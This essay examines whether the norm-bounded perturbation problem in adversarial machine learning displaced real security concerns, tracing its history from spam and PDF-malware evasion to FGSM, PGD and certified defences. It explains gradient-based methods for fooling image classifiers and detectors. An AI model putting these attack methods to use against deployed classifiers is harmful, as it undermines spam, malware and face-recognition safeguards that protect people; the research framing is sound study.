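# When tractable formalizations crowd out the real problem in safety research

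## What does it mean for a formal problem to replace the real one?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can make machine-learning systems fail, and of how to stop them. Its best-known exhibit is a photograph of a tabby cat. In October 2017 a student group at MIT published the picture in LabSix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017). The students had altered it so slightly that a person sees no difference, and Google's InceptionV3, a program that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, now labelled it guacamole. Nobody stands to gain from this. The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini, in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, called the cat "not a real threat", and also put the number of papers on the underlying problem at more than nine thousand in ten years. (Researchers had noticed the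 effect itself by 2013. The cat came later and became the standard illustration.)

Many of those papers grew out of a broad, vague worry that people with something to gain might fool the software that filters spam, detects malware or checks faces. Most of the papers on defences studied the narrow, exact question of how to keep a classifier correct when an attacker can change each input by at most a fixed amount. That question is a formalization, a precise mathematical problem that researchers substitute for an informal concern so that they can study it, solve it or measure progress. Safety research can hardly do without formalizations, since nobody can run an experiment on a vague worry. But a formalization can also crowd out the original concern, which here means that it ends up with the effort and standing that people meant for the concern.

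### How the cat became guacamole

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a probability for each possible label. The classifier InceptionV3 takes a picture of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 numbers in total. Its output for a given picture depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training.

Training requires a loss, which measures how wrong the model is on a given example. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. This loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each of the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters. Each slope gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. Gradient descent trains the model by repeatedly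 computing the gradient and nudging every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

An attack uses the same method as training. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), describes training as adjusting the parameters to lower the loss on fixed pictures, and an attack as adjusting the picture to raise the loss while the parameters stay fixed. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer instead lowers the loss measured against that answer.

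Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* gives a few lines of code for altering the cat photograph. The program moves every colour value slightly in the direction that makes "guacamole" more probable, then pulls back any value that differs from the original by more than 2/255 of the full brightness range. It does this a hundred times. The loss fell from 4.19 at step 10 (a probability of about 1.5% for guacamole) to 0.58 at step 20 (56%) and 0.009 at step 100 (just over 99%).

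The result was fragile at first. When LabSix rotated the picture slightly, the classifier labeled it a tabby cat again. The group then built attacks that survive rotation, including a 3D-printed turtle that InceptionV3 classified as a rifle from every viewpoint.

### What counts as a small change

The limit of 2/255 makes the problem mathematical, and stating that limit requires a norm, a rule that assigns one size to a whole list of changes. Suppose a grey picture has three pixels, with brightness values 100, 150 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, and an attacker changes them to 102, 149 and 198. The change, usually written δ, is (2, −1, −2).

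The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, ignoring signs:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max(2, 1, 2) = 2$$

The l-2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{2^2 + 1^2 + 2^2} = 3$$

Now suppose the attacker leaves the outer pixels unchanged and brightens the middle one by 3. This second change has size 3 in both norms, so it is as large as the first in the l-2 norm but larger in the l-infinity norm.

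A norm ball is the set of all changes whose size is at most some limit ε. For three pixels and ε = 2, the l-infinity ball is a cube, since each pixel can move by up to 2 independently of the others. The l-2 ball is a round ball that fits inside that cube. The change (2, −1, −2) is in the cube but outside the round ball. The choice of norm matters much more in a real photograph. The cat's change was at most 2/255 in the l-infinity norm, but spread over 268,203 values, that can add up to an l-2 norm of about 4 (with brightness running from 0 to 1). Flipping five pixels from black to white gives roughly the same l-2 norm, but it produces a few bright specks, while the cat's change is invisible.

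The ball is one part of a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that any claim about a defence needs a threat model, because without one the claim is either impossible or trivial to refute. In the cat's case, the attacker wanted the label "guacamole", knew every parameter of the model, and could use any picture inside the l-infinity ball around a given photograph. The attacker's action space is the set of inputs or moves that the threat model allows. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err.

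Seen from the defender's side, this becomes the perturbation problem: keep the classifier correct on every point of the ball. Mądry and colleagues write it as a search for parameters θ that make the worst case as mild as possible, on average over pictures x with correct labels y:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

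The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly under the attacks the threat model allows.

The formal problem uses two proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the things people care about. Robust accuracy is a proxy for security, and the norm is a proxy for looking the same. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that the field wanted the second proxy because swapping a cat for a dog is not an interesting attack, so the attacker's picture has to stay close to the original in some sense. The norm captures that sense only roughly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that sliding a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one in any of these norms. For example, if a row of three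 pixels shifts from black-white-black to black-black-white, the l-infinity norm of the change is 255, the largest possible value.

### The streetlight effect and Goodhart's law

People who complain about convenient research problems usually reach for one of two ideas, and neither is quite the same as crowding out.

The streetlight effect takes its name from a joke about a drunk who looks for a lost wallet under a streetlight because the light is better there. An ethnographer writing in The New Republic defines it as researchers' tendency to study what is easy to study. This tendency may explain how crowding out happens, as may the taste for solvable puzzles that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described, but it does not establish that anything was lost. The easy problem might also be the real one, or the researchers working on it might never have worked on anything else.

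Goodhart's law concerns measures. In the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, quoted in Parker, Parsons and Azevedo's *Goodhart's Law*, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's original version, as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) recount in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, was about statistical regularities, which tend to collapse once people use them for control. Gilmer and colleagues count adversarial examples as an instance of the law, because the probability a classifier assigns to "guacamole" is a good guide to whether a photograph shows guacamole until somebody optimizes for it. Crowding out can happen even when the measure stays reliable. Robust accuracy could accurately measure performance on the perturbation problem, and the problem could still occupy people who would have done more good elsewhere.

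### Three failures and the evidence for each

When critics say that a formalization has replaced the real problem, they may mean that it omits something essential, that its solutions do not transfer, or that it draws effort away from better problems. Each of these can be true without the others. A formalization can omit nearly everything and still teach methods that transfer. Researchers study toy problems, which are deliberately simplified, in the hope that they will teach something about harder ones. A worthless formalization draws away very little effort if only three people work on it. A fairly faithful one can still do damage if everybody works on it and neglects a more urgent problem.

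To show that a formal problem leaves something out, someone has to compare its threat model with the world. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that an attacker would want to fool and where the attacker's changes would have to be indistinguishable from the original. They found no compelling case. Observed attacks support this finding. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) from the US standards agency NIST, describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing webpages. Among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimization. The study covers only one detector, and attackers might turn to gradients if cropping stopped working. Still, it is the right kind of evidence because it concerns what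 attackers do that the formal problem leaves out.

Every formalization omits something, so a formal problem replaces the real one only when the omission matters. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model, in which an attacker can only change an input within a small ball around it, "highly limited". They defend work on it anyway because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. Rando and colleagues similarly describe robustness within the ball as necessary but not sufficient. This reasoning is sound when the real attacker can make every change within the ball. It is weaker when the attacker holds a mask up to a camera and cannot set individual pixels.

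Whether solutions transfer is a separate question, and the way to answer it is to try a solution on something closer to the real problem. Gilmer and colleagues did this with the best defence then available on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The defence's designers had trained it to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues dropped the limit and required only that the digit stay clearly legible. When they altered background pixels freely but left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone, the defence's robustness fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also defeated the defence. This typically took about six tries and required no knowledge of the model.

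A single defence that fails outside its own threat model shows little, because nobody claimed it would work there. Showing that solutions fail to transfer requires a pattern across many of them. Gilmer and colleagues assert that there is one, writing that the best solutions to the norm-bounded problem essentially optimize the score directly and seem not to generalize to other threat models. But seven years later, Rando and colleagues still describe the perturbation problem as largely unsolved, so all the transfer tests so far have tested partial solutions. We don't know whether a full solution would transfer better.

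Crowding out is the hardest of the three to show, because it is a claim about what people would otherwise have done. Nine thousand papers are a sign of popularity, but we have no baseline to compare them with. Some of the people who wrote them might have worked on spam filtering or malware detection, where real attackers were already active. Others might have worked in a different part of machine learning or never entered the field.

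*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) makes a proper comparison in a laboratory experiment. Groups of players chose twice among five options of unknown value, and saw everyone's first-round results before choosing again. Some groups learned the value of one option in advance. When that option was middling, they were 56% less likely to find the best outcome than groups that began with no information, and they earned 5% less. Learning about a poor option in advance had no significant effect. The paper attributes the harm to free-riding. A player who tries an unknown option bears the risk alone, while everyone learns from the result, so each player has reason to choose the decent known option and let others explore.

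The same economists then looked at research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. Where work before 2000 had found a promising but suboptimal gene, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than where all the early leads had looked poor. Diseases with good early leads may differ from the rest in other ways, but the result held up when the economists made use of the fact that some human genes have counterparts in mice, which makes those genes cheaper to study and means they tend to be studied sooner.

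This evidence is about genes, but the same study design would work for formalizations such as the norm ball. To show that the perturbation problem crowded out other work, someone would need to compare how researchers' topics, jobs and conference acceptances changed after it became standard with how they changed in neighbouring areas that never had such a convenient score. They would also need to show that researchers could have worked on a better problem at the time, because little was lost if the only alternative was a vague worry.

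It is an open question whether crowding out happened in adversarial machine learning, or in formal work on human preferences, power and ideal agents, interpretability (the effort to work out what happens inside neural networks), and proofs of security and safety. In each of these areas, it is easier to find evidence that a formalization omitted part of the real problem, or that its results failed to transfer, than evidence that it diverted effort. Omission or failed transfer does not show that effort was diverted.

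## How did small image perturbations become the standard problem?

Researchers were already studying attacks on classifiers in 2004, and their first subject was spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with costs and gains. In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 points for every message that got through and lost 1 point for every word added to it, so the spammer's own incentives ruled out adding more than 20 words. A spammer also has no reason to edit an email so heavily that it stops selling the product.

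The filter was naive Bayes, then the usual choice for spam, which adds up the evidence that each word provides for or against a message. On a collection of 2,893 emails it missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when nobody tampered with them. The spammer then added the words most typical of legitimate mail, and all 481 got through. Dalvi and colleagues built a second filter that asks, for each incoming email, which spam messages a rational spammer might have turned into it. They tried three kinds of tampering:

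| Spammer's method | Spam missed by the standard filter (of 481) | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Adds words, paying per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The second filter had an unrealistic advantage, since it knew the spammer's costs exactly and the spammer didn't know it existed. When the two sides kept taking turns, neither settled on a fixed strategy. The words that spammers added began to look like signs of spam, so spammers dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, and spammers went back to using them.

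Barreno and colleagues followed in 2006 with a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, their work distinguishes a spammer who must deliver one particular message from one who is content to deliver any message.

By 2013 this line of research had most of the mathematics that later work on images would use. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. An attacker can easily add objects to a PDF, and keywords with them, but removing an object tends to corrupt the file. The attack could therefore only raise the counts, and only up to a fixed total:

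$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}, \quad x \ge x^0$$

Here x⁰ is the list of keyword counts in the original file, g is the detector's score for maliciousness, and d is the number of keywords added. Biggio and colleagues solved the problem by gradient descent, moving the file back to the edge of the allowed region whenever a step went outside it. Adding five to ten keywords almost always defeated a linear detector. Attackers who could not see inside the detector and had only 100 sample files to build an imitation of it did nearly as well.

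*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks, notes that later researchers used the same optimization to attack deep networks with images. Biggio and colleagues had already tried images. They made a classifier read a handwritten 3 as a 7, called this a toy example, and moved on to PDFs. They wanted the distance d to reflect the attacker's effort, which it does literally for a PDF.

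### A surprise about smoothness

Later in 2013 a second group arrived at similar mathematics with no attacker in mind. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were interested in how networks generalize. Neural networks had just become good at recognizing images, and people assumed that a network which classifies a picture correctly will also get a nearly identical picture right. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by looking for the smallest change r that gives an image x some chosen wrong label l:

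$$\min_r \; \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Biggio and colleagues had limited how much the attacker could change an input and looked for the change that did the most damage. This search is for the smallest change that does a given amount of damage, which makes sense for someone who wants to know how smooth a network is.

The search succeeded on every image they tried. The network labelled every picture in one set an ostrich after changes too small for a person to notice. Random noise did far less harm. The classifier still labelled 51% of handwritten digits correctly when noise made them hardly readable, but designed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

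The changes also worked on networks they were not designed for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the same collection of digits. Changes designed for the first network, scaled up somewhat, made the second misclassify 43% of images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. The weakness therefore could not be only a quirk of one training set.

The paper describes the altered images as blind spots and suggests training on them to improve accuracy on ordinary images. It makes no claim about security. It also speculates that such inputs are so improbable that they almost never appear in test data, which would matter little if the concern were an attack, since an attacker can produce improbable inputs on purpose. But the term "adversarial examples" did suggest security. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a keynote lecture to a security workshop, Goodfellow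 (2018) recalls coining it while helping to write the paper.

### Labels without human raters

Before hundreds of people could work on this surprising phenomenon, they needed an easy way to score results and a quick way to generate attacks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) provided both.

Attacks are hard to score because a test set has correct labels only for its own images. If an attacker may submit any picture, a person has to look at each one and decide what it shows, and a program can generate millions. Goodfellow and colleagues describe training on adversarial examples as replacing the human with a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". If a photograph shows a cat, so does every point in a small enough ball around it. A computer can therefore search the ball for a point where the classifier's answer changes and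 count the result as a mistake without human review. This technique, label propagation, makes robust accuracy easy to measure.

On this view, the ball should be as large as possible while the true label stays the same throughout. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the changes ought to be imperceptible. He would have preferred to test classifiers on every possible image, and the ball was only the region where labels were available without extra work. The 2014 experiments on digits changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the full brightness range, which anyone can see. The paper justifies this on the grounds that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

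Label propagation also gave Goodfellow a reason to prefer the l-infinity norm. In one comparison from the lecture, a 4 and a 9 from the digit collection are only 2.83 apart in the l-2 norm. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a 4 by 4.8 in that norm but leaves it clearly a 4. An l-2 ball big enough to include this harmless noise would therefore include some 9s, which would be wrongly labeled as 4s. In the l-infinity norm, the noise moves the 4 by only 0.3, while the nearest digit of another kind is 0.76 away, so a ball can include the noise and exclude the other digits. Goodfellow adds that this argument applies to images, and that for malware the relevant changes are those that preserve what the code does.

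### How tiny changes add up

The cheap attack came out of an explanation for why adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that the cause was how nonlinear deep networks are. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the reverse, and began with the simplest classifier there is, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε, and write ηᵢ for the change to input i. The score moves by the sum of the terms wᵢηᵢ. Each term can be at most ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker reaches that maximum by raising the input where its weight is positive and lowering it where the weight is negative. The largest possible shift is therefore

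$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon \, m \, n$$

where m is the mean absolute weight and n the number of inputs. The l-infinity size of the change is ε however many inputs there are, but the effect on the score grows with n.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Suppose a linear classifier's weights have a mean absolute value of 0.01, and each input can change by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing one input then moves the score by only about 0.0003 on average, but changing them all to push the score in the same direction moves it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the classifier uses the logistic function to turn scores into probabilities, that is enough to lower the probability of the correct label from 62% to 38%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if every weight has size 0.01, they typically shift the score by less than 0.02.

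A neural network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep networks close to linear because that makes them easier to train. Over a short distance the gradient of the loss with respect to the image can then stand in for the weights, which gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \, \text{loss}(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The new method computes the gradient once, then moves every pixel by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss. Szegedy and colleagues had needed to run a long optimization for every image. The new method took one step, and it still made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

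The attack was fast enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to run during training, so the network could learn from new adversarial examples throughout. This adversarial training cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. In one experiment, it also lowered the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The abstract mentions only this second benefit, the improvement in ordinary accuracy. Two years later, anyone could run the attack with a single function call, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) explains.

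The linear explanation has held up less well than the attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it on networks whose output consists of many linear pieces that meet at bends. If the explanation were right, an image and its adversarial counterpart should lie on the same piece, but they lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more bends than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that the theory's basic assumption is false and attributes its continued popularity to the attack's success. The attack can work even if the theory is wrong, because it only needs to increase the loss, and the loss can increase across any number of bends.

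### How norms became the convention

By 2016, researchers were treating small perturbations as the work of an attacker. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) cited self-driving cars and malware detection as motivation and targeted a defence called defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the softened output probabilities of a first. Early tests suggested that this defence cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

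Carlini and Wagner attacked it by solving

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The function f is zero or less exactly when the network gives the label the attacker wants. Of the seven versions they tried, the one they found most effective measures how far the wanted label's raw score falls below the highest other score. If the constant c is too small, the attack puts little weight on changing the label, and if it is too large, the attack puts little weight on keeping the change to the picture small, so they searched for the smallest value that worked. The attack succeeded on 100% of images against distilled networks under the l-2, l-infinity and l-0 norms, the last of which counts how many pixels have changed.

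They chose those three norms because earlier papers had used them, and because the designers of distillation had claimed security under two of them. They write that no such measure captures human perception perfectly, that they "pass no judgement on exactly which distance metric is optimal", and that finding a good one is an important question for future work. The choice was reasonable for their purpose, because refuting a claim of security under some norm requires an attack whose changes to the image are small under that norm.

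The standard measures of distance between images outlasted the purpose they were chosen for. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) recalls that several earlier papers had never defined what they meant by a "close" image, or had used strange distances of their own. He writes that an attack that worked for all the common norms "kind of set up these distances as the common ones used". Five years after it appeared, the paper presenting that attack was the sixth most cited ever published at a computer security conference.

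Carlini regrets that the paper mentioned only norm-bounded attacks, since in many real settings an attacker can change an input drastically or make up a new one. He also regrets giving the impression that the field began in 2014. He had not read the earlier security literature, and newcomers now sometimes read his paper as an introduction to the subject. He doubts that reading the older work would have changed much, because his problems were different enough to need new methods. He may be right about the methods, but the spam and malware papers began with what attackers want and what they give up by making each change, and a newcomer who started with Carlini and Wagner would not have seen that approach. Carlini's account is one participant's recollection, though it closely fits the 2016 text.

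### One problem for attackers and defenders

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the field a single problem statement, the min-max formula from the previous section. In the inner problem the attacker searches for the worst change, and in the outer problem the defender searches for parameters. Most earlier attacks and defences turned out to be rough ways of solving one of these problems. The fast gradient sign method, for example, tries to solve the inner problem in one step.

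Mądry and colleagues solved the inner problem by projected gradient descent, which repeats a small version of that step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x \, \text{loss}(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back to the nearest permitted value. With a limit of 8 brightness levels and steps of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 can reach 108 after four steps up, and Π returns it to 108 if a fifth step raises it further. The same kind of loop had made a classifier label the cat as guacamole, and Biggio and colleagues had used a similar one on PDFs. To train a robust network, Mądry and colleagues ran the loop on each batch of images and then adjusted the parameters to lower the loss on the altered versions.

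This wasn't guaranteed to work, because the loss can have many separate peaks inside the ball and the loop might stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted the loop from 100,000 random points around each of several images. It reached many different peaks, all of nearly the same height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, so a network that withstood this attack should also withstand other gradient-based attacks.

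Their digit classifier kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack, with changes limited to 8 levels out of 255. The public leaderboard RobustBench later adopted the same limit. They released both networks and invited other researchers to break them. Carlini thinks this attack deserved to replace his own, which was too complicated, but admits that having a name also helped.

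The formula does not require a norm. Its set of allowed changes "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary", and could have contained every PDF with up to ten extra keywords. To describe what an attacker can do, Mądry and colleagues used the l-infinity ball, and they left better notions of similarity to future research. They took the ball from the 2014 paper, in which Goodfellow and colleagues had used it to copy labels.

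### The fruit fly

In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow told the security workshop that most research on adversarial examples was about "a specific toy game". He called norm balls "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is easy to keep and breeds fast. He thought the game was worth playing because it was clear and defenders found it extremely hard to win. But he said it was "not a current, applied security problem", and he titled one slide "Real Attacks Will not be in the Norm Ball".

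Goodfellow had hoped that a simple idea might solve the toy game and, because nobody had tailored it to the ball of allowed changes, also work on inputs that are hard to score. He called the outcome disappointing because the best defences optimized the score directly and did not work outside the ball. Even the digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues failed when attackers switched to the l-1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes.

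Other researchers described the same game as a security problem. Mądry and colleagues open with autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection, and write that their findings "suggest that secure neural networks are within reach". Their mathematical claim is more careful and covers only attacks in the allowed set, but their experiments do not test whether real attackers stay within that set. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, cite seventy papers that likewise treat robustness to restricted changes as making a model more secure.

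Goodfellow also tried to broaden the term he had coined. By 2018 he preferred the definition given earlier, which does not require a small change. His example was his own phone photo of an apple in a mesh bag, which a state-of-the-art vision model had tagged only as "material". But the narrower meaning has survived. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as the result of a small, well-crafted change to a natural input, and credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing the phenomenon.

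## What did the perturbation problem leave out?

In the perturbation problem, somebody hands the attacker a photograph, and the attacker may adjust each pixel a little. Few real attackers work under either condition. A spammer writes the message from scratch, and a thief with a stolen phone can hold anything at all in front of its camera. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by who chooses the starting input and what about it has to survive the attack, which gave them five action spaces:

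| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Who would attack this way |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell | No convincing case |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | Someone on a banned list who must get past face-recognition cameras and guards |
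| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a particular kind of payload | Spammers and malware authors |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

The pirate streaming a boxing match has to get past software that compares streams with copyrighted ones. The viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they will put up with cropping, a thick border or footage of somebody's television screen. Pirates already do these things, and some have hidden whole films inside 360-degree videos.

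The first row has no attacker because Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing one who needed an invisible change. Subtlety often helps an attacker, for example by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually make a visible one or start from a different picture. Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches, and they could have missed a case. They also knew of no applied work that had used the standard rules to secure a real system. This is stronger evidence than their failure to find an attacker, because people writing about defences had every reason to supply an example.

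### Stop signs, malware and faces

Those papers' most common example was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. In one well-known experiment, the alterations were easy to see. Someone who wants to cause a crash can instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, and people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them, so a car has to cope with missing and spurious signs no matter how robust its classifier is.

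Malware is a better example, because the attackers exist and make money. But in the perturbation papers, the attacker starts with a random malicious program and can change only a limited number of the detector's features. Real malware authors write their own code and only need it to run. The sophisticated ones already encrypt the harmful part and randomize the routine that decrypts it. In slides on attacks against real systems, Carlini (2021) wrote of malware that "Lp perturbations don't matter", where Lp is the general name for this family of norms. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some older security research on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism. One of the spam papers even limited the number of changes, but gave a realistic reason for the limit.

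For face recognition, the papers cited an experiment in which specially designed glasses made a system mistake the wearer for someone else. At a guarded checkpoint, the attacker also has to fool the guard, and a good prosthetic disguise would fool both the guard and the system. Without a guard, the attacker can wear anything. In both cases, nobody measures how much the disguise changes the attacker's face.

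### The attack that changes nothing

An attacker may not need to change the input. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. This works on any classifier that makes mistakes, and it works better on many defended ones, because defences often reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. The defended photograph classifier from Mądry and colleagues labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. An attacker sending it random test images would need about eight tries on average (1/0.127), compared with twenty for an undefended network with 95% accuracy.

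Gilmer and colleagues found people doing roughly this for fun with Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog. Users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post about their paper, quotes a related experiment in which researchers shifted and rotated each image at random ten times and kept the worst result. This cut accuracy by 26% on handwritten digits and by 72% on CIFAR-10. The post advises defenders to worry about internet trolls trying "all sorts of stupid things" before worrying about sophisticated adversaries.

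Goodfellow was one of the paper's authors and disagreed with this part of it, so a separate passage sets out his view. He argued that a standard test set is also a poor picture of real use, and that the sheer number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them against other models. The fast gradient sign method picks out one point near each image, a vanishingly small share of all possible pictures, yet an undefended network is very likely to err there. He thought defenders should estimate how often an attacker will be present and choose a model accordingly. If attackers send a share p of the inputs, a model's overall accuracy is

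$$(1-p)\,A_{\text{clean}} + p\,A_{\text{attack}}$$

The classifier from Mądry and colleagues scores 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack. Suppose the undefended alternative scores 95% and 0%. The defended model is then better only if

$$45.8\,p > (95 - 87.3)(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p > \frac{7.7}{53.5} \approx 14\%$$

For a different defence, which Goodfellow had helped to design, the published break-even point was 7.1%.

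This is a sensible way to decide, and Goodfellow is right that an error an attacker can find on demand is worse than one that occurs by chance. But the 45.8% holds only if attackers stay inside the perturbation ball. If they send ordinary photographs instead, the defended model in this example is worse at every value of p.

### Similar pictures outside the ball

Gilmer and colleagues defeated the digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues by changing only the background, or by drawing a line across the image. Their attacker represented someone trying to upload a banned photograph, who must keep the content recognizable but can change anything else. They counted a pixel as background if it was more than two steps from every pixel brighter than 0.7, and let the attack set the background freely.

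A larger ball would not have helped. In every norm of this kind, the images with altered backgrounds were so far from the originals that a ball big enough to include them would also have included pictures of other digits.

The trouble is that norms compare pictures pixel by pixel and people don't. Take a picture of 32 by 32 pixels with black and white columns, each one pixel wide, and slide the pattern sideways by one pixel. A viewer sees the same stripes, but every black pixel has turned white and every white one black. In the l-infinity norm the change is 255, about 32 times the usual limit of 8. In the l-2 norm, with brightness running from 0 to 1 and 3,072 colour values, its size is

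$$\sqrt{3072 \times 1^2} \approx 55.4$$

The largest change that the usual limit allows has an l-2 size of only about 1.7. Shifting an image of stripes is the extreme case. A shift changes most photographs less than it changes stripes, but usually still by far more than the limit allows.

### Different pictures inside the ball

Norms can also be wrong in the opposite way, giving a small distance between two pictures in which people see different things. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, built attacks that exploit this. In their invariance-based examples, the picture changes to show something else but the model's answer stays the same, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. In one, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, and models that were too insensitive to the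 change still classified it as a 3.

The l-infinity norm also allows this. Suppose full ink counts as 1, blank paper as 0, and each pixel may change by up to 0.4. An attacker can fade an unwanted stroke to 0.6 and add a new one at 0.4, which may be enough for people to read another digit. If the original digit is pure black and white, a classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 would get the same input after rounding as before the attack. Its prediction would never change within the ball, so it would be perfectly robust there, but it would be wrong about every digit that people now read differently.

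Tramèr and colleagues made 100 such images automatically, by moving each digit towards the nearest example of a different digit, and one of them edited other images by hand. They asked 40 people to label the results. With a limit of 0.4, 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones got a new label that at least 70% of the people who saw them agreed on.

They tested these images on a defence with certificates, which are proofs that no allowed change to a given input can alter the model's answer. The certificates guaranteed at least 87% accuracy on test digits under changes of up to 0.4. On the automatic images, the model still gave the original label 96% of the time, but its answers matched people's labels on only 63%. On the handmade images they matched on 12%, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proofs were correct, but the model kept its original answer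 on many images where the right answer had changed.

Robust models did worse here than undefended ones. Among the automatically generated images that stayed within the 0.3 limit and that people gave a new label, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and the classifier from Mądry and colleagues never did. Those figures rest on few images, since the automatic attack changed people's labels only about a fifth of the time at that limit. But the same pattern appeared under other norms, and it grew stronger as Tramèr and colleagues trained models to withstand larger changes.

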